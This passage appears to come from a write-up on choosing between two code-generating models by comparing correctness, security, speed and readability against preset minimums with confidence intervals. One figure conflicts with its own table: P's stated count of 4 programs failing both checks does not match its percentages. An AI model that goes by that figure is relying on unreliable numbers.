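|---|---|---|
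| Works | 90% | 86% |
| Secure | 88% | 86% |
| Works and secure | 79% | 84% |
| Works but insecure | 11% | 2% |
| Speed | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Readability | 0.52 | 0.63 |

P has better average correctness, security and speed than Q, but its joint success is lower because its failures overlap less. Only 4 of P's 400 programs fail both checks, compared with 48 of Q's.

Before the test, the team set two requirements. At most 5% of programs may work but be insecure, since these are the most likely to go into use unnoticed. At least 70% must be both working and secure, because otherwise a model could meet the first requirement by writing nothing useful. Each requirement must hold at the less favourable end of the 95% interval. Among models that meet both, speed takes priority over readability.

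Both models meet the second minimum, with lower limits of about 75% for P and 80% for Q. Only Q meets the first, because its 2% has an upper limit of just under 4%, while P's 11% has an interval of about 8% to 14%. The team chooses Q even though speed is the priority, because the priority applies only to models that meet both minimums. If the team had allowed 15%, both models would have qualified and the team would have chosen P. The team therefore has to set the limit before anyone sees the results.

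The joint success rates also favour Q. Q alone succeeded on 44 tasks and P alone on 24, a difference of 5 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 95% interval about 1 to 9). The team should still check that Q beats the original model, both when each model gets one attempt and when each gets the same larger number of attempts.

The team could try to make P acceptable by scanning its programs before users see them. Suppose the scanner catches 75% of the insecure programs and wrongly rejects 10% of the secure ones. The share of working but insecure programs would fall from 11% to just under 3%, with an upper limit just below 5%. But joint success would fall to 71%, with a lower limit of about 66%, so P would now miss the other minimum. Letting P generate another program after each rejection might fix that, but Q should then get the same number of attempts.
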